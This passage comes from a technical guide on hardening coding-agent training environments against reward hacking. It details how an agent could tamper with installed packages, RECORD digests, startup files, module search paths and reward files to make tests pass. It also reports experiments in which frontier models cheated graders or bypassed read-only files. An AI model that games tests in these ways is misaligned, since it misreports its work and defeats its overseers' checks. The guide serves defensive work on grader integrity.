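
Two of the four lines have no digest. `RECORD` can't contain its own digest, because adding it would change the file. Compiled copies usually have none because Python generates them from the source, and the specification lets an installer omit them from `RECORD`. This is fine for finding accidental damage, but a grader that relies on `RECORD` will miss altered compiled copies.

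`RECORD` is optional, and Linux distributions may remove or rename it to stop pip from changing packages that the system manages. The interpreter and the standard library aren't packages in this sense, so `RECORD` files don't cover them. Some widely used packages also have `RECORD` files with duplicate lines or malformed digests, and a strict script will raise false alarms on those.

Schütze and Woodruff (2025) report in *PEP 815* that neither pip nor uv, a newer installer for Python packages, verifies the hashes in `RECORD` during installation. Both tools check the archive's digest instead. The wheel specification states that installers verify every hash in `RECORD` while extracting the files, but even an installer that did so would check them only once, before the agent started work.

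An agent that can write to `checks/__init__.py` can usually write to the `RECORD` file too. It can alter the module, compute the new digest and put it in `RECORD`, so that every file still matches. When someone on a mailing list asked what stops an attacker from doing this, the Python developer Thomas Kluyver (2018), in *Removing wheel signing features from the wheel library*, agreed that `RECORD` gives no protection unless something else verifies it. He said this could be done by signing `RECORD` or distributing its digest separately.

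The wheel format had two kinds of signature file for `RECORD`, but neither caught on. When Schütze and Woodruff searched GitHub, they found eight distinct results for one kind and none for the other, compared with about 635,000 for `RECORD`. In January 2026, Python's maintainers accepted their proposal to deprecate both kinds. The remaining option is to keep a separate list of hashes, which suits training environments well because the builder already controls a machine outside the container.

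A check that works through `RECORD` line by line also misses any file that isn't listed there. If the agent adds a `.pth` file or pytest plugin, the check still passes because every original file still has its original digest. Searching for unlisted files helps, but a planted package can include its own `RECORD` with correct digests for its files. To recognize such a package as new, the builder needs to know what the environment contained before the agent started.

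`RECORD` also doesn't identify the archive the files came from. *PEP 0710* notes that auditing installed files this way requires a pre-computed database of the files in each archive. A builder protecting only one image needs a much smaller database, covering the files in that image.

### What other package managers check

uv's *hash.rs* defines two levels of checking. By default uv verifies a digest if the lockfile has one and ignores its absence. With `--require-hashes`, every package needs one. uv also prefers a package that is already installed to one from the index, unless the user passes `--reinstall`, so rerunning an installation has the same weakness as it does with pip.

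The Go programming language comes closer to checking unpacked files. Go's *package dirhash* computes a digest over a directory tree instead of the raw bytes of an archive, so Go can recompute the digest from the files on disk. When Go downloads a module, it compares the digest with the one in the project's `go.sum` file or in an online checksum database. Go then extracts the verified archive into a cache that builds read from directly, as *Life of a Go module* describes. Go makes the extracted directories read-only by default, though an agent running as root can undo that.

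Go doesn't recompute the digests at each build. According to a comment in Go's source code, a check modelled on the one for `go.sum` "does not detect modifications made to the module cache directory itself". Running `go mod verify` rehashes the extracted files, but it relies on digests stored in the cache and the project, where an agent in a shared container may be able to rewrite them.

npm and pnpm, which install JavaScript packages, and Cargo, which does the same for Rust, also record a digest for each archive in their lockfiles and check it at download. npm verifies data again when it reads it back from its cache. pnpm keeps unpacked files in a central store and by default checks a modified file there before linking it into a project. Neither tool checks the installed files again when a program loads them. Cargo keeps a digest for every file when a project stores copies of its dependencies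 in its own source tree, but the list of digests is stored next to the files, as with `RECORD`.

These checks are mainly useful against a bad download or a damaged cache. Their designers assumed that whoever runs the installer is trying to install the genuine package, but an agent rewarded for passing tests may not be.

### A manifest outside the container

An external manifest is a list of files with the digest that each should have, stored where the agent can't write. The builder makes it once per image and uses it after every rollout:

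1. After the last installation step in the image build, create a container from the finished image without starting it, then compute a digest for every file in it.
2. Store the resulting manifest on the machine that manages the rollouts, under the image's own digest, so that nobody compares a container with the wrong manifest.
3. When the agent submits, stop the container. This ends every process in it, including any that the agent left running.
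4. From the host, read the stopped container's file system and compute the digests again.
5. Report the files that have changed, the files that are missing and the files that are new.
6. Start the grader only after the comparison has finished.

Docker can write a container's file system to a single tar archive with `docker export`, and it can do this for a container that isn't running. The following functions read such an archive and compare two manifests:

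```python
import hashlib
import tarfile

def build_manifest(stream, skip):
    entries = {}
    with tarfile.open(fileobj=stream, mode="r|") as archive:
        for item in archive:
            if item.name.startswith(skip):
                continue
            if item.isreg():
                data = archive.extractfile(item)
                value = hashlib.file_digest(data, "sha256").hexdigest()
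            else:
                value = item.linkname
            entries[item.name] = (item.type, value)
    return entries

def compare(before, after):
    common = before.keys() & after.keys()
    changed = {path for path in common if before[path] != after[path]}
    missing = before.keys() - after.keys()
    added = after.keys() - before.keys()
    return changed, missing, added
```

The manifest includes links and directories as well as regular files, because an agent could replace a package directory with a link to a directory of its own. The `skip` argument is a tuple of paths that the agent is supposed to change, such as `("app/", "tmp/")`. Listing the paths to skip is safer than listing the directories to check, because a directory forgotten from a list of directories to check would go unchecked. Forgetting one in `skip` only causes false alarms, which the builder will notice on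 the first honest run.

Running the comparison on the host matters as much as storing the manifest there, because a tampered library could make a hashing program inside the container report false hashes. `docker export` leaves out mounted volumes, so the builder has to keep the packages off those volumes and make sure Python doesn't search them for modules.

Some honest rollouts will change files that the manifest covers. Python writes compiled copies of modules, and a few packages store caches in their own directories, even though PyPA strongly discourages this. Compiling all modules during the image build prevents most of these changes. For the rest, the builder can run the reference solution, see which paths change, and exempt each one individually. Exempting whole directories would be unsafe because Python may load code from them. If the builder exempts compiled copies, the grader has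 to start without them, because the agent could hide changes in them.

An agent that installs packages for good reasons can add and change many files. To check them, the builder can install the same version from the index on a clean machine and compare the two sets of files. If they match, the agent installed the genuine package, but the builder still has to decide whether the grader should use it.

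### One changed line in an assertion module

In another example with the `checks` package, the builder's image contains version 1.4.0, which has a 2,310-byte module. During a rollout, the agent changes one line of the module so that `assert_equal` never raises an error. The new line is as long as the old one, so the file size stays the same, and the agent resets the modification time to its earlier value. The change doesn't appear in the submitted patch, and a check of version numbers, sizes and times doesn't detect it.

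Both the `RECORD` script and the external manifest notice the edit, because one different byte is enough to change the digest. The two checks give different results once the agent goes further:

| What the agent does | Pinned install run again | `RECORD` script | External manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes one line of the module | not noticed | noticed | noticed: 1 changed file |
| Also updates the digest in `RECORD` | not noticed | not noticed | noticed: 2 changed files |
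| Alters only the module's compiled copy | not noticed | usually not noticed | noticed, unless exempt |
| Adds a startup file to site-packages | not noticed | not noticed | noticed: 1 added file |
| Changes the function in memory during grading | not noticed | not noticed | not noticed |

The table assumes that all three checks run with trustworthy tools and that the `RECORD` script checks only listed files. A version that also searched for unlisted files would find the startup file.

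For the first row, the report would list one path, `checks/__init__.py`. A reviewer can then compare the altered file with the genuine one and judge in seconds whether the changed line is tampering or a forgotten print statement.

### What the comparison costs

The cost depends mainly on how much data there is to hash. Assume that the manifest covers 1.5 GB of files and that one processor core computes SHA-256 digests at 1 GB per second, which is plausible for a recent processor with dedicated instructions for it. Each rollout then needs

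1.5 GB ÷ 1 GB/s = 1.5 s

and 10,000 rollouts need 15,000 seconds, or about 4.2 hours of processor time. The total grows in proportion to the size of the environment and falls with the hashing speed:

| Data hashed per rollout | Speed | Time per rollout | Time for 10,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 GB | 1 GB/s | 1.5 s | 4.2 hours |
| 1.5 GB | 0.5 GB/s | 3 s | 8.3 hours |
| 6 GB, for instance with GPU libraries | 1 GB/s | 6 s | 16.7 hours |
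| 0.1 GB of changed files only | 1 GB/s | 0.1 s | 17 minutes |

These figures exclude the time to read the files from disk and to stop and restart the container. An environment with tens of thousands of small files will also take longer than its size suggests. But rollouts run in parallel, so running 100 at a time cuts the wait from 4.2 hours to two and a half minutes. The 1.5 seconds adds 0.25% to a ten-minute rollout.

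The last row of the table shows the obvious way to hash fewer files. Docker normally keeps a container's changes apart from the image, so the builder needs to hash only the paths that `docker diff` lists. This is safer than skipping files whose size and modification time look unchanged, because a program in the container can set a file's modification time but can't edit Docker's records. Using `docker diff` works only if the packages are in the image. If the Python environment is on a mounted volume, the builder has to hash everything.

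Stopping the container can be more disruptive than hashing, because some tasks ask the agent to leave a server running, and stopping the container ends that server. The builder could pause the container during the comparison and resume it afterwards, but then any other process the agent left behind would resume too.

### The gap between checking and use

The comparison checks the files as they were when the program read them, but the grader loads them later. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* gap. Even a fast comparison gives a leftover process time to alter a module that the program has already hashed, since replacing a small file takes a few milliseconds at most.

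Stopping the container first rules out this case, but the tests have to import the submission during grading, so the agent's code runs again after the check. If the account that runs the tests can write to site-packages, the submission can change a module on disk before the grader loads it. It can also change a module in memory, as o3 did when it disabled the function that the grader's timer relied on.

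The builder can run the comparison again when grading ends. This catches a submission that leaves an altered file behind, but not one that restores the original before it exits. To prevent that, the builder has to remove the submission's write access to the packages while the tests run. Even then, the grader's process may hold an altered copy in memory.

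## Making the dependency layer read-only

To prevent changes to packages on disk, the builder has to deny both the agent and the submission write access to the *dependency layer*, the part of a container's file system that holds the interpreter and installed packages. The read-only layers that make up a container image don't stop an agent from changing what the grader loads.

### How a container hides an unchanged file

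According to Docker's *Storage drivers*, each layer of an image records the differences from the layer below. When Docker starts a container, it adds a writable layer on top, and programs in the container see all the layers as one file system. Recent versions of Docker store images differently by default, but the layers work the same way.

The first time the agent edits `checks/__init__.py`, the assertion module from the earlier examples, Docker copies the whole file from the image into the writable layer and applies the edit to the copy, a method known as *copy-on-write*. Any program that opens the path from then on gets the copy, so Python imports the altered `assert_equal`, which accepts 41 as equal to 42. The original module is still intact in the image, but programs in the container can no longer read it.

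Deletion works similarly. According to Docker's *OverlayFS storage driver*, Docker puts a marker called a whiteout in the writable layer to hide the file below. Changing a file's permissions or owner can also trigger a copy, so a copy doesn't prove that the contents changed.

A program that opened the file for reading before the first write continues to read the image's version, while programs that open it later get the copy. A checker inside the container that already had the file open could therefore hash the original bytes just before the grader loads the altered ones.

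The image's digest identifies what a new container will start with, so it doesn't change during the rollout, whatever the agent does. To protect the packages in the current container, the builder has to block writes to them.

### Ways to block the write

The simplest way to make the dependency layer read-only is to install the packages as root and run the agent under another account. Root must also own the directories above the packages, and the agent must have no way to gain root access, such as `sudo` without a password.

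Read-only file permissions don't protect the packages if the agent is root. Linux divides root's powers into units called capabilities, and Red Hat's *Chapter 8. Linux Capabilities and Seccomp* lists those that Docker grants by default. They include bypassing file permission checks and changing a file's owner. Removing these two capabilities from a root agent doesn't help much, because root still owns the packages and an owner can make its files writable.

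A read-only mount is stronger. The builder keeps the packages in a directory on the host and attaches it when starting the container:

```
docker run --user agent \
    --mount type=bind,src=/srv/grader-env,dst=/grader,readonly \
    task-image
```

The kernel blocks any write through this mount, even from root. To get around this, an agent running as root would have to change the mount or put another one over it. Both need the `SYS_ADMIN` capability, which, according to the monitoring company Datadog, covers mounting and unmounting file systems. Red Hat's list of Docker's default capabilities doesn't include it, and a process can't regain a capability that Docker dropped before the container started. But containers started with `--privileged` do have it, and some builders use that option for tasks that run Docker inside the container.

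The read-only setting applies only inside this container. If another container mounts the same host directory as writable, an agent there can change the packages for every container that shares it. The mount point should also sit directly under the root directory, because an agent that controls a parent directory may be able to move that directory aside and build a replacement at the same path.

Docker's `--read-only` option extends the protection to the container's whole root file system. Datadog notes that writes then fail everywhere outside mounted volumes and temporary directories. The builder therefore has to list each place where legitimate work needs to write, usually the project, `/tmp` and the agent's home directory. Tenable's *5.13 Ensure that the container's root filesystem is mounted as read only*, a rule for auditing containers, warns that some packages may break without such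 a list. Running the reference solution and the tests will find most of the missing entries. With this option, `docker diff` becomes nearly useless as a record of the agent's work because it omits mounted volumes.

The kernel can also verify data as it reads it. A Linux feature called dm-verity does this for a whole read-only device. A tool hashes each 4,096-byte block in advance, packs the digests into new blocks, hashes those, and repeats until one root digest remains. Whenever the kernel reads a block from the device, it checks the block against this tree and returns an error if they don't match. For a 1.5 GB environment, which has 366,211 blocks, each tree block holds 128 digests of 32 bytes, so the tree needs

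2,862 + 23 + 1 = 2,886 blocks

or about 11.8 MB, less than 1% of the data. A related feature, fs-verity, covers individual files. It makes their contents read-only but doesn't stop a user with write access to the directory from replacing them.

Verification doesn't protect files under a container's writable layer, because the first write to a file creates an unverified copy above it. The builder still needs a read-only mount, which is normally enough by itself if the agent can't escape the container. Verification is worth adding mainly when someone else could alter the host's disk, for example on shared storage.

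| Option | What it requires | What a root agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Root-owned files | an agent account with no route to root | edit the packages |
| Read-only mount | control over how the container starts | nothing with Docker's default capabilities; with `SYS_ADMIN`, cover the mount with another |
| Read-only root file system | a tested list of writable directories | the same as for a read-only mount |
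| dm-verity | a prepared device, a trusted root digest and a read-only mount | the same as for a read-only mount |
| fs-verity | a file system that supports it and a program that checks the digests | replace whole files, unless their directory is read-only |

### Code that loads from somewhere else

In an experiment, three frontier coding agents often got around a read-only file to make failing tests pass instead of stopping to report the obstacle. Protecting a package directory prevents changes to its files, but Python may load other files instead.

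A module in the project directory, or in a directory named by `PYTHONPATH`, can still shadow a protected package. `PYTHONPYCACHEPREFIX` makes Python keep compiled modules in a separate directory tree. If the agent can write to that tree, Python may run an altered copy of a module whose source is read-only. The grader inherits these variables if it starts from the agent's shell or from a shell that reads a profile the agent can edit.

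Python also has a package directory for each user, normally under `~/.local`, and searches it before the system's site-packages. Startup files there run too. When pip can't write to the system's site-packages, it installs into the user's directory by default, so an honest agent that upgrades a library may override the version the grader was supposed to use. A virtual environment normally excludes the user's directory.

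The Python documentation lists command-line options that close most of these routes:

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| `-P` | keeps the script's directory or the current directory off the front of the search path (Python 3.11 and later) |
| `-E` | ignores environment variables whose names begin with `PYTHON` |
| `-s` | leaves out the user's package directory |
| `-I` | combines `-P`, `-E` and `-s` |
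| `-S` | skips the `site` module, and with it site-packages and the startup files there |

A grader should use `-I` by default. `-S` is stricter, but it requires the grader to add its package directory to the search path itself. `-S` is rarely necessary if that directory is read-only, because any startup files in it came from the builder.

These options control only the interpreter. Once pytest is running, it may put a test directory at the front of the search path, and a `pythonpath` setting in the project's configuration can do the same. Pytest also reads its own variables, such as `PYTEST_ADDOPTS` and `PYTEST_PLUGINS`, which `-I` doesn't affect. The grader can avoid these by starting pytest from a small launcher:

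```python
import sys
import pytest

sys.path.append("/app")
sys.exit(pytest.main([
    "-c", "/grader/pytest.ini",
    "--import-mode=importlib",
    "/grader/tests",
]))
```

The command that starts it also clears the environment:

```
env -i PATH=/usr/bin:/bin /grader/bin/python -I /grader/run_tests.py
```

Here `/app` comes last on the search path, so `/app/checks.py` can't replace the real `checks` package. The configuration file and the tests come from the protected directory, and the chosen import mode doesn't change the search path. This order would be wrong for a task that involves repairing NumPy itself, because the tests would import the protected copy instead of the one the agent repaired.

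### Tasks that need an installation

Blocking writes to the packages also blocks legitimate installations. One solution is to install everything in advance and close the network. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng and colleagues build each task's toolchains into its image, and in 56 of the 69 tasks the agent can reach only the model's interface over the network. The other 13 tasks, which have public network access, are all migrations, in which the agent moves an old project to newer releases of its dependencies.

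Letting an otherwise unprivileged agent run `apt` through `sudo` amounts to giving it root, because Debian packages can contain scripts that `apt` runs as root during installation. An agent that can build its own package, as one did in the SETA display task, can put any commands in those scripts.

Python packages are easier, since pip doesn't need root to install into an environment that the agent owns. The builder can also open the network for the agent and close it for the grader. In an example from the *Network Policy* of Harbor, a framework that runs agents on tasks in containers, the agent may contact `pypi.org` and a model provider, while the grader has no network access. The grader's packages must then be installed beforehand. However, access to `pypi.org` lets the agent search for a published fix, as one agent did when working on a bug in pytest.

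### One environment for the agent and one for the grader

The agent can have a writable Python environment while the grader uses a read-only one. Suppose the builder creates both from the same lockfile. The agent owns `/opt/work`, where it can install and upgrade packages. The grader's environment, `/grader`, also contains the test runner and the comparison functions.

The protection has to extend beyond `/grader`. A virtual environment has no standard library of its own, so it uses the one in the base installation, which Python locates through a file called `pyvenv.cfg`. The interpreter also depends on the system's C library. Root's ownership of `/usr` protects the base installation and the C library if the agent has an ordinary account. But an agent that must be root to install system packages can rewrite the shell and the C library even when `/grader` is read-only, so grading in a separate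 container is better for such tasks.

Honest submissions can fail under this design. If the agent's fix imports a library it installed in `/opt/work`, the import fails in `/grader` and the grader assigns 0. The builder can include every library the reference solution needs, but another correct solution may need something else. If the submission is a command-line program, the tests can run it with the interpreter in `/opt/work` and compare its output in `/grader`. This approach is harder to use for a function that returns Python objects.

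The design also fails, without any error message, if the grader runs the wrong interpreter. Image builders often put the agent's environment first on `PATH`, the list of directories that the shell searches for commands, so that `python` and `pip` work as the agent expects. Suppose the agent has altered `checks` in `/opt/work`, where the project is also installed, and `answer()` still returns 41:

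| Command in the test script | Interpreter that runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| `pytest /grader/tests` | `/opt/work/bin/python` | 1 |
| `python -I /grader/run_tests.py` | `/opt/work/bin/python` | 1 |
| `/grader/bin/python -I /grader/run_tests.py` | `/grader/bin/python` | 0 |

In the first two cases, the shell finds the agent's command first, and the tests load the altered helper. Isolated mode makes no difference, because it still runs the agent's interpreter with the agent's packages. A manifest check of `/grader` would pass, since nothing there has changed.

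The example test script in Harbor's *Task Structure* has this weakness if it runs in the agent's container. It starts the tests with `uvx pytest`, and the shell runs the first `uvx` it finds on `PATH`. (`uvx` is a command that fetches and runs Python tools.) Harbor recommends absolute paths in test scripts to avoid problems with relative ones, and it makes sense to use them for programs such as `uvx` too.

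The launcher could also check that `sys.prefix` is `/grader` and that `checks` came from there. This would catch a builder's mistake, such as a `PATH` that changed in a new image, but it wouldn't reliably catch an attack, because a startup file in the agent's environment could falsify both values before the check runs.

### Which account runs the submission

Ownership protects the packages only from code that runs under another account. The builder therefore has to choose an account for the agent during the rollout and another for the submission during grading. Harbor has an optional setting for the agent and one for the grader:

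```toml
[agent]
user = "agent"

[verifier]
user = "root"
```

These are the values in Harbor's example. Setting both is safer than relying on defaults, which differ between systems. For example, Docker's default user is root, while E2B, a sandbox provider that Harbor supports, uses an ordinary account.

According to Harbor's *Core Concepts*, the grader runs in the agent's container by default. With the settings above, the agent can't edit root-owned packages. But the test script runs as root, and if it imports the submission, the submitted code also runs as root and can rewrite those packages during grading. The script should switch to an unprivileged account before it runs any submitted code. That account must not be able to write to `/logs/verifier/`, where Harbor reads the reward.

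The tasks in *Multi-step SWE* use Harbor's format, with a separate grading container, but Zeng and colleagues still treat the submitted code as potentially hostile. Their graders ignore any binaries the agent left and rebuild the program from source. They build and run it as an unprivileged user that cannot write the reward file or read the expected outputs, then terminate its processes before computing the reward.

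The team added such restrictions after attacking its own graders. In a task about the Go toolchain, a submitted C program passed 62 of 133 cases by reading the expected outputs from their absolute path. That wouldn't have earned the reward by itself, since a step must pass every check. The team made the outputs readable only by root. In a task to build a file server, a background process overwrote the reward file with a 1, and the step passed. The grader now sends the score through a channel that the agent can't write to.

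Separate accounts work well in *Multi-step SWE* because the graders test a program from outside, through its command line, interface, network protocol or file format. When pytest imports the submission, the tests and the submission run in the same process under the same account, so even an unprivileged submission can alter the test runner in memory.

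## Reinstalling or starting fresh at grading time

Read-only packages interfere with tasks that involve installing software. Instead, the builder can let the agent change its packages during the rollout and restore the originals before the tests run. The builder can do this in three ways, from weakest to strongest: reinstall the packages in the used container, create a new Python environment there, or start a fresh grading container. The weaker methods rely more on tools that the agent could have altered.

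### Reinstalling in the used container

The cheapest method is a forced reinstallation from a requirements file that the agent can't edit:

```
python -m pip install --force-reinstall --no-deps \
    --require-hashes --no-cache-dir -r /grader/requirements.txt
```

If the agent has altered only `assert_equal` in the installed `checks` package, reinstalling the package or starting from a fresh environment at grading time restores the original helper. The test then rejects 41 when it expects 42, and the grader assigns 0.

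But pip is a package in site-packages too, and it runs on the interpreter the agent has been using. Any startup file in site-packages runs before pip. An altered pip could skip the hash comparison and still report success. Two of the eight known attacks listed by Zeng and colleagues target the grader's downloads and installations, so reinstalling creates an opportunity for attack that might not otherwise exist.

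Reinstalling a package also leaves behind a plugin or startup file that the agent added to site-packages, because pip removes only the files listed in the package's `RECORD`. If that startup file alters `assert_equal` in memory whenever Python starts, 41 will still pass even if every file in `checks` has the right digest after the reinstallation.

The agent can edit pip's configuration files to point to another server, but a genuine pip with hash pins rejects any archive with the wrong digest. However, the agent can also set a different installation directory, in which case pip reports success but leaves the altered copy of the package where it was.

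Forced reinstallation is still useful for undoing honest changes. If an agent upgraded pytest while exploring and didn't change it back, reinstalling restores the version the builder tested the environment with. Reinstalling doesn't protect against an agent that is trying to cheat.

### Installed files that share storage with the cache

Some installers save disk space by hard-linking installed files to their cached copies, so both names refer to the same file on disk. Editing an installed module in place can therefore change the cached copy too, and reinstalling from that cache puts the altered module back.

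uv and pnpm can both install in this way. uv has a link mode with the options clone, copy, hardlink and symlink, and its default depends on the version and the operating system. pnpm normally tries to clone a file first, then falls back to a hard link and finally to a copy. A clone shares storage only until someone writes to it, so edits to a clone don't reach the cache.

Whether an edit to an installed file changes the cached copy also depends on how the agent makes the edit. Many editors write a new file and then give it the old name, which breaks the link between the two copies, while a program that writes into the existing file changes both. With Docker's usual storage driver, the first write to a file from the image normally copies the file only under the name being edited, so the cached copy keeps its original contents. The link stays intact if the agent ran the installer itself during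 the rollout, because both names are then in the container's writable layer.

The builder can check a particular setup in a few seconds:

```
stat -c '%h %i' site-packages/checks/__init__.py
```

The first number is how many names the file has, and the second identifies the file on its file system. If the count is above one, the file has another name, quite possibly in the cache. Setting uv's link mode or pnpm's import method to `copy` avoids the problem.

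An agent that owns the cache directory can edit the cached files directly, without needing a hard link, so the grader should never install from a cache that the agent could write to. This matters most when many rollouts share a cache, because one agent's edit could affect the grading of other attempts.

### A new virtual environment in the same container

A new virtual environment starts with an empty site-packages, so it leaves behind both the altered packages and the added ones. The builder can create one and fill it like this:

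```
env -i PATH=/usr/bin:/bin \
    /usr/local/bin/python3 -I -m venv /grade/env

env -i PATH=/usr/bin:/bin PIP_CONFIG_FILE=/dev/null \
    /grade/env/bin/python -I -m pip install \
    --no-cache-dir --require-hashes --no-deps \
    -r /grade/requirements.txt
```

The second command uses absolute paths and an empty environment, as before, and also sets `PIP_CONFIG_FILE` to `/dev/null` so that pip ignores all its configuration files. The account that runs these commands must own `/grade`, and the agent must not be able to write there.

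The new environment still depends on the old container. It uses the base interpreter and standard library, and it gets pip from an archive bundled with the base installation. A `sitecustomize` module in the standard library's directory still runs in the new environment. The shell, the C library and any processes the agent left running also remain.

Whether this is good enough depends mostly on the agent's privileges. If the agent had an ordinary account and root owns the base installation, the new environment starts with genuine files, and the builder only has to kill leftover processes first. If the agent was root, it could have altered everything the two commands rely on, including `env`.

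### What each procedure leaves in place

A fresh grading container replaces all of this at once. The table assumes that the agent had root access and that the builder uses the commands above.

| Part of the environment | Forced reinstallation | New virtual environment | Fresh grading container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered package files | replaced, if pip is genuine | left behind | left behind |
| Added modules and startup files in site-packages | still active | left behind | left behind |
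| Installer | the agent's copy | new copy from the agent's base installation | from the image |
| Interpreter and standard library | the agent's | the agent's | from the image |
| Index settings | the agent's | ignored, if the tools are genuine | from the image |
| Download cache | ignored, if pip is genuine | ignored, if pip is genuine | from the image |
| Running processes | still running | still running | left behind |
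| Submitted project files | all still there | all still there | only those on the output list |

A fresh container can still go wrong in the case shown in the last row, because the output list may include libraries or test configuration along with the agent's work. The new container also must not share writable volumes with the agent's container. If both mount the same package directory, the agent's changes will be there when the grader starts.

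### Replaying a patch in a new container

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *One to More, More to One*, describe how a team at Alibaba does this when training coding agents on repository tasks. Their evaluator never scores the container in which the agent worked. It carries out these steps instead:

1. Extract the agent's source changes as a patch.
2. Remove unsupported binary sections from the patch, along with files that the image's own software is known to generate.
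3. Start a new sandbox from the same image.
4. Reset the repository to the base revision, which is the commit where the task begins.
5. Apply the cleaned patch and nothing else.
6. Add the hidden tests and run them.

The first step discards most tampering with dependencies because the patch doesn't include changes to site-packages, shell settings or background processes. The second step removes any compiled code the agent placed inside the repository. It would also remove legitimate binary output, such as an image or a trained model, so tasks that require such output need an output list instead of a patch.

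The order of the last two steps matters because hidden tests added after the patch overwrite any file of the same name that the agent submitted. If the tests were added first, the patch could overwrite them.

Resetting a repository can also break its packages if it removes Git tags, because some projects work out their version number from these tags when they build. Without them, these projects would fail or report the wrong version. Before training, Zhao and colleagues delete commits and tags later than the base revision so that agents can't find the published fix in the Git history, but they keep the earlier tags.

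### Rebuilding from source

Applying a patch changes the source files but doesn't necessarily change what the tests import. If the image has the project installed in editable mode, Python imports the patched source directly. An ordinary installation leaves a separate copy of the unfixed project in site-packages, and the tests may import that copy and fail every honest submission. Compiled code must be rebuilt in either case, so the images that Zhao and colleagues use include commands for rebuilding the project as well as testing it.

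In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng and colleagues rebuild from source. Copying the agent's own build would be faster, but the builder couldn't tell whether the binary came from the submitted source. A task can also exclude build outputs from the files copied to the grading container. The task of writing a Lua interpreter does this, so the agent's compiled version never reaches the grader.

Source files can hide a binary too. In one task, the agent must write a compiler for Protocol Buffers, Google's data format. When the team attacked its own graders, one submission contained a small C program and a compressed copy of Google's official compiler. The build unpacked that compiler, the C program ran it, and the step passed. The grader now searches every file the agent can write, including inside compressed files, for the original project's code.

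A rebuild also runs submitted code, because build scripts are programs, so it needs the same kind of unprivileged account as the tests.

### How much separation reduces cheating

The best measurements come from Zeng and colleagues, who tested separate grading on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. The first version of each task's output list was deliberately broad and included the whole working directory, `/app/`.

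The team then ran three models on the original and separated versions before repairing the graders any further. Each model made three attempts per task in each condition, or 306 attempts. An attack counted as successful only if it earned the full reward and the judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, confirmed that it was a hack. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded before and after separation.

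| Model | Honest solves | Cheating, no hints | Cheating, with eight known attacks | Cheating, with the grader's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.1 → 94.4 | 69.9 → 30.1 | 95.4 → 18.3 | 99.3 → 96.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 90.5 → 91.2 | 43.5 → 19.9 | 88.2 → 3.9 | 82.4 → 89.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7 → 81.4 | 23.2 → 19.9 | 23.2 → 3.3 | 83.3 → 78.4 |

The column with the known attacks is the most relevant to package tampering. All eight attacks, such as replacing the interpreter, depend on the grader running in a container that the agent has altered. For Claude Opus 5, separation reduced the success rate in this condition by 77 percentage points.

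That figure still doesn't measure dependency tampering. None of the eight attacks edits an installed comparison function. The closest one replaces the installed pytest launcher, and four of the others get a passing reward written before any package can affect the result. The attackers were also free to ignore the hints, and the count includes every kind of hack that worked.

The hints, a list of known attacks, may also have misled the attackers once the grader had moved. After separation, every model did worse with hints than without them. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 18.3% of attempts with the list and 30.1% without it, presumably because it spent some of its effort on methods that could no longer work. The fall from 95.4% to 18.3% therefore shows that separation blocks these attacks, but it overstates how safe the environment became. The 30.1% rate is a better measure of the remaining risk.

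The last column shows that attackers who could read the grader's source succeeded about as often as before, and GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded more often. It's hard to see how separation could make cheating easier. One possible explanation is that these attackers also learned that the tests would run elsewhere, and so looked for weaknesses in the tests instead of the environment. Whatever the reason, separation doesn't help much against an attacker who knows exactly what the tests check and can submit files that satisfy them.

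Separation doesn't seem to have hurt honest agents. Their solves rose by only two to four attempts out of 306, which is probably noise. But the team had already excluded tasks that a weaker model couldn't solve after the conversion, so any task that separation broke completely would be missing from the table.

The selection was more drastic on SETA, the collection that includes the virtual display task. Of its 241 tasks, 155 passed the checks that followed separation. Some of the other 86 may have failed because they were too hard for the weaker model, not because they can't run in separate containers. A builder converting an existing collection should still expect to lose some tasks or repair them by hand.

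Separation also helped less on SETA. Claude Opus 5's success rate fell from 98.7% to 39.1% with the known attacks, and from 90.1% to 62.8% without hints. Many SETA graders accept a plausible report or configuration file without testing whether the system works, and an agent can fake those files in any container. On 53 KernelBench tasks, by contrast, the rate without hints fell from 93.1% to 3.1%. The team had also moved the timing of GPU programs out of the submission's process in those tasks, so the separate container doesn't account for the whole drop.

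### Repairing the tests without separating them

The same experiments included a version that kept the shared container and repaired the grader instead. A single weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, attacked and repaired the grader for up to 15 rounds per task. The full method separated the grader first, then did the same.

| Environment, attacked by Claude Opus 5 | No hints | Eight known attacks | Grader's source |
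|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Repairs only | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| Separation only | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separation and repairs | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Without hints, separation alone did slightly better than all the rounds of repair in a shared container, and against the known attacks it did far better. The repairs also cost an estimated $1.28 per task in model fees.

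This fits how the attacks work. A repair changes the grader's code, but an agent that controls the interpreter or shell can stop that code from running. In a shared container, the repairing model can at best add checks that run on the same altered interpreter.

Among attackers who could read the source, repairs reduced the success rate by 33 percentage points when the grader had its own container, compared with 6.5 points in the shared container. A builder with limited time should move the grader to its own container before working on the tests.

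### Start-up time

Starting a container takes time for every rollout. If it takes 20 seconds, then 1,000 rollouts need

1,000 × 20 s = 20,000 s ≈ 5.6 container-hours

The 20 seconds is an illustration. The actual time depends on whether the image is already on the machine, how many files the builder copies into the container, and whether the project needs a rebuild.

The added time hardly matters for long tasks. *Multi-step SWE* has 574 steps, each with its own grading container, and gives the agent 1,298 hours in total. At 20 seconds per container, grading all the steps once would add 3.2 hours, or about 0.25%. The same 20 seconds adds 17% to a task that an agent finishes in two minutes.

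Running containers in parallel shortens the wait but needs more machines. Zhao and colleagues collect 128 rollouts for each training update, eight for each of 16 tasks, and give each sandbox four processor cores and 16 GiB of memory. If all 128 graders started at once with the same allowance, they would need 512 cores and 2 TiB of memory. The builder can free most of this capacity by stopping each agent's container immediately after extracting the patch.

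Grading containers can also start while the agent is still working, as long as the agent can't reach them over the network. But each container should grade only one submission. Submitted code may have changed the installed packages, so a builder who reuses a container to save 20 seconds risks grading the next submission with tampered dependencies.

### Failed downloads and withdrawn versions

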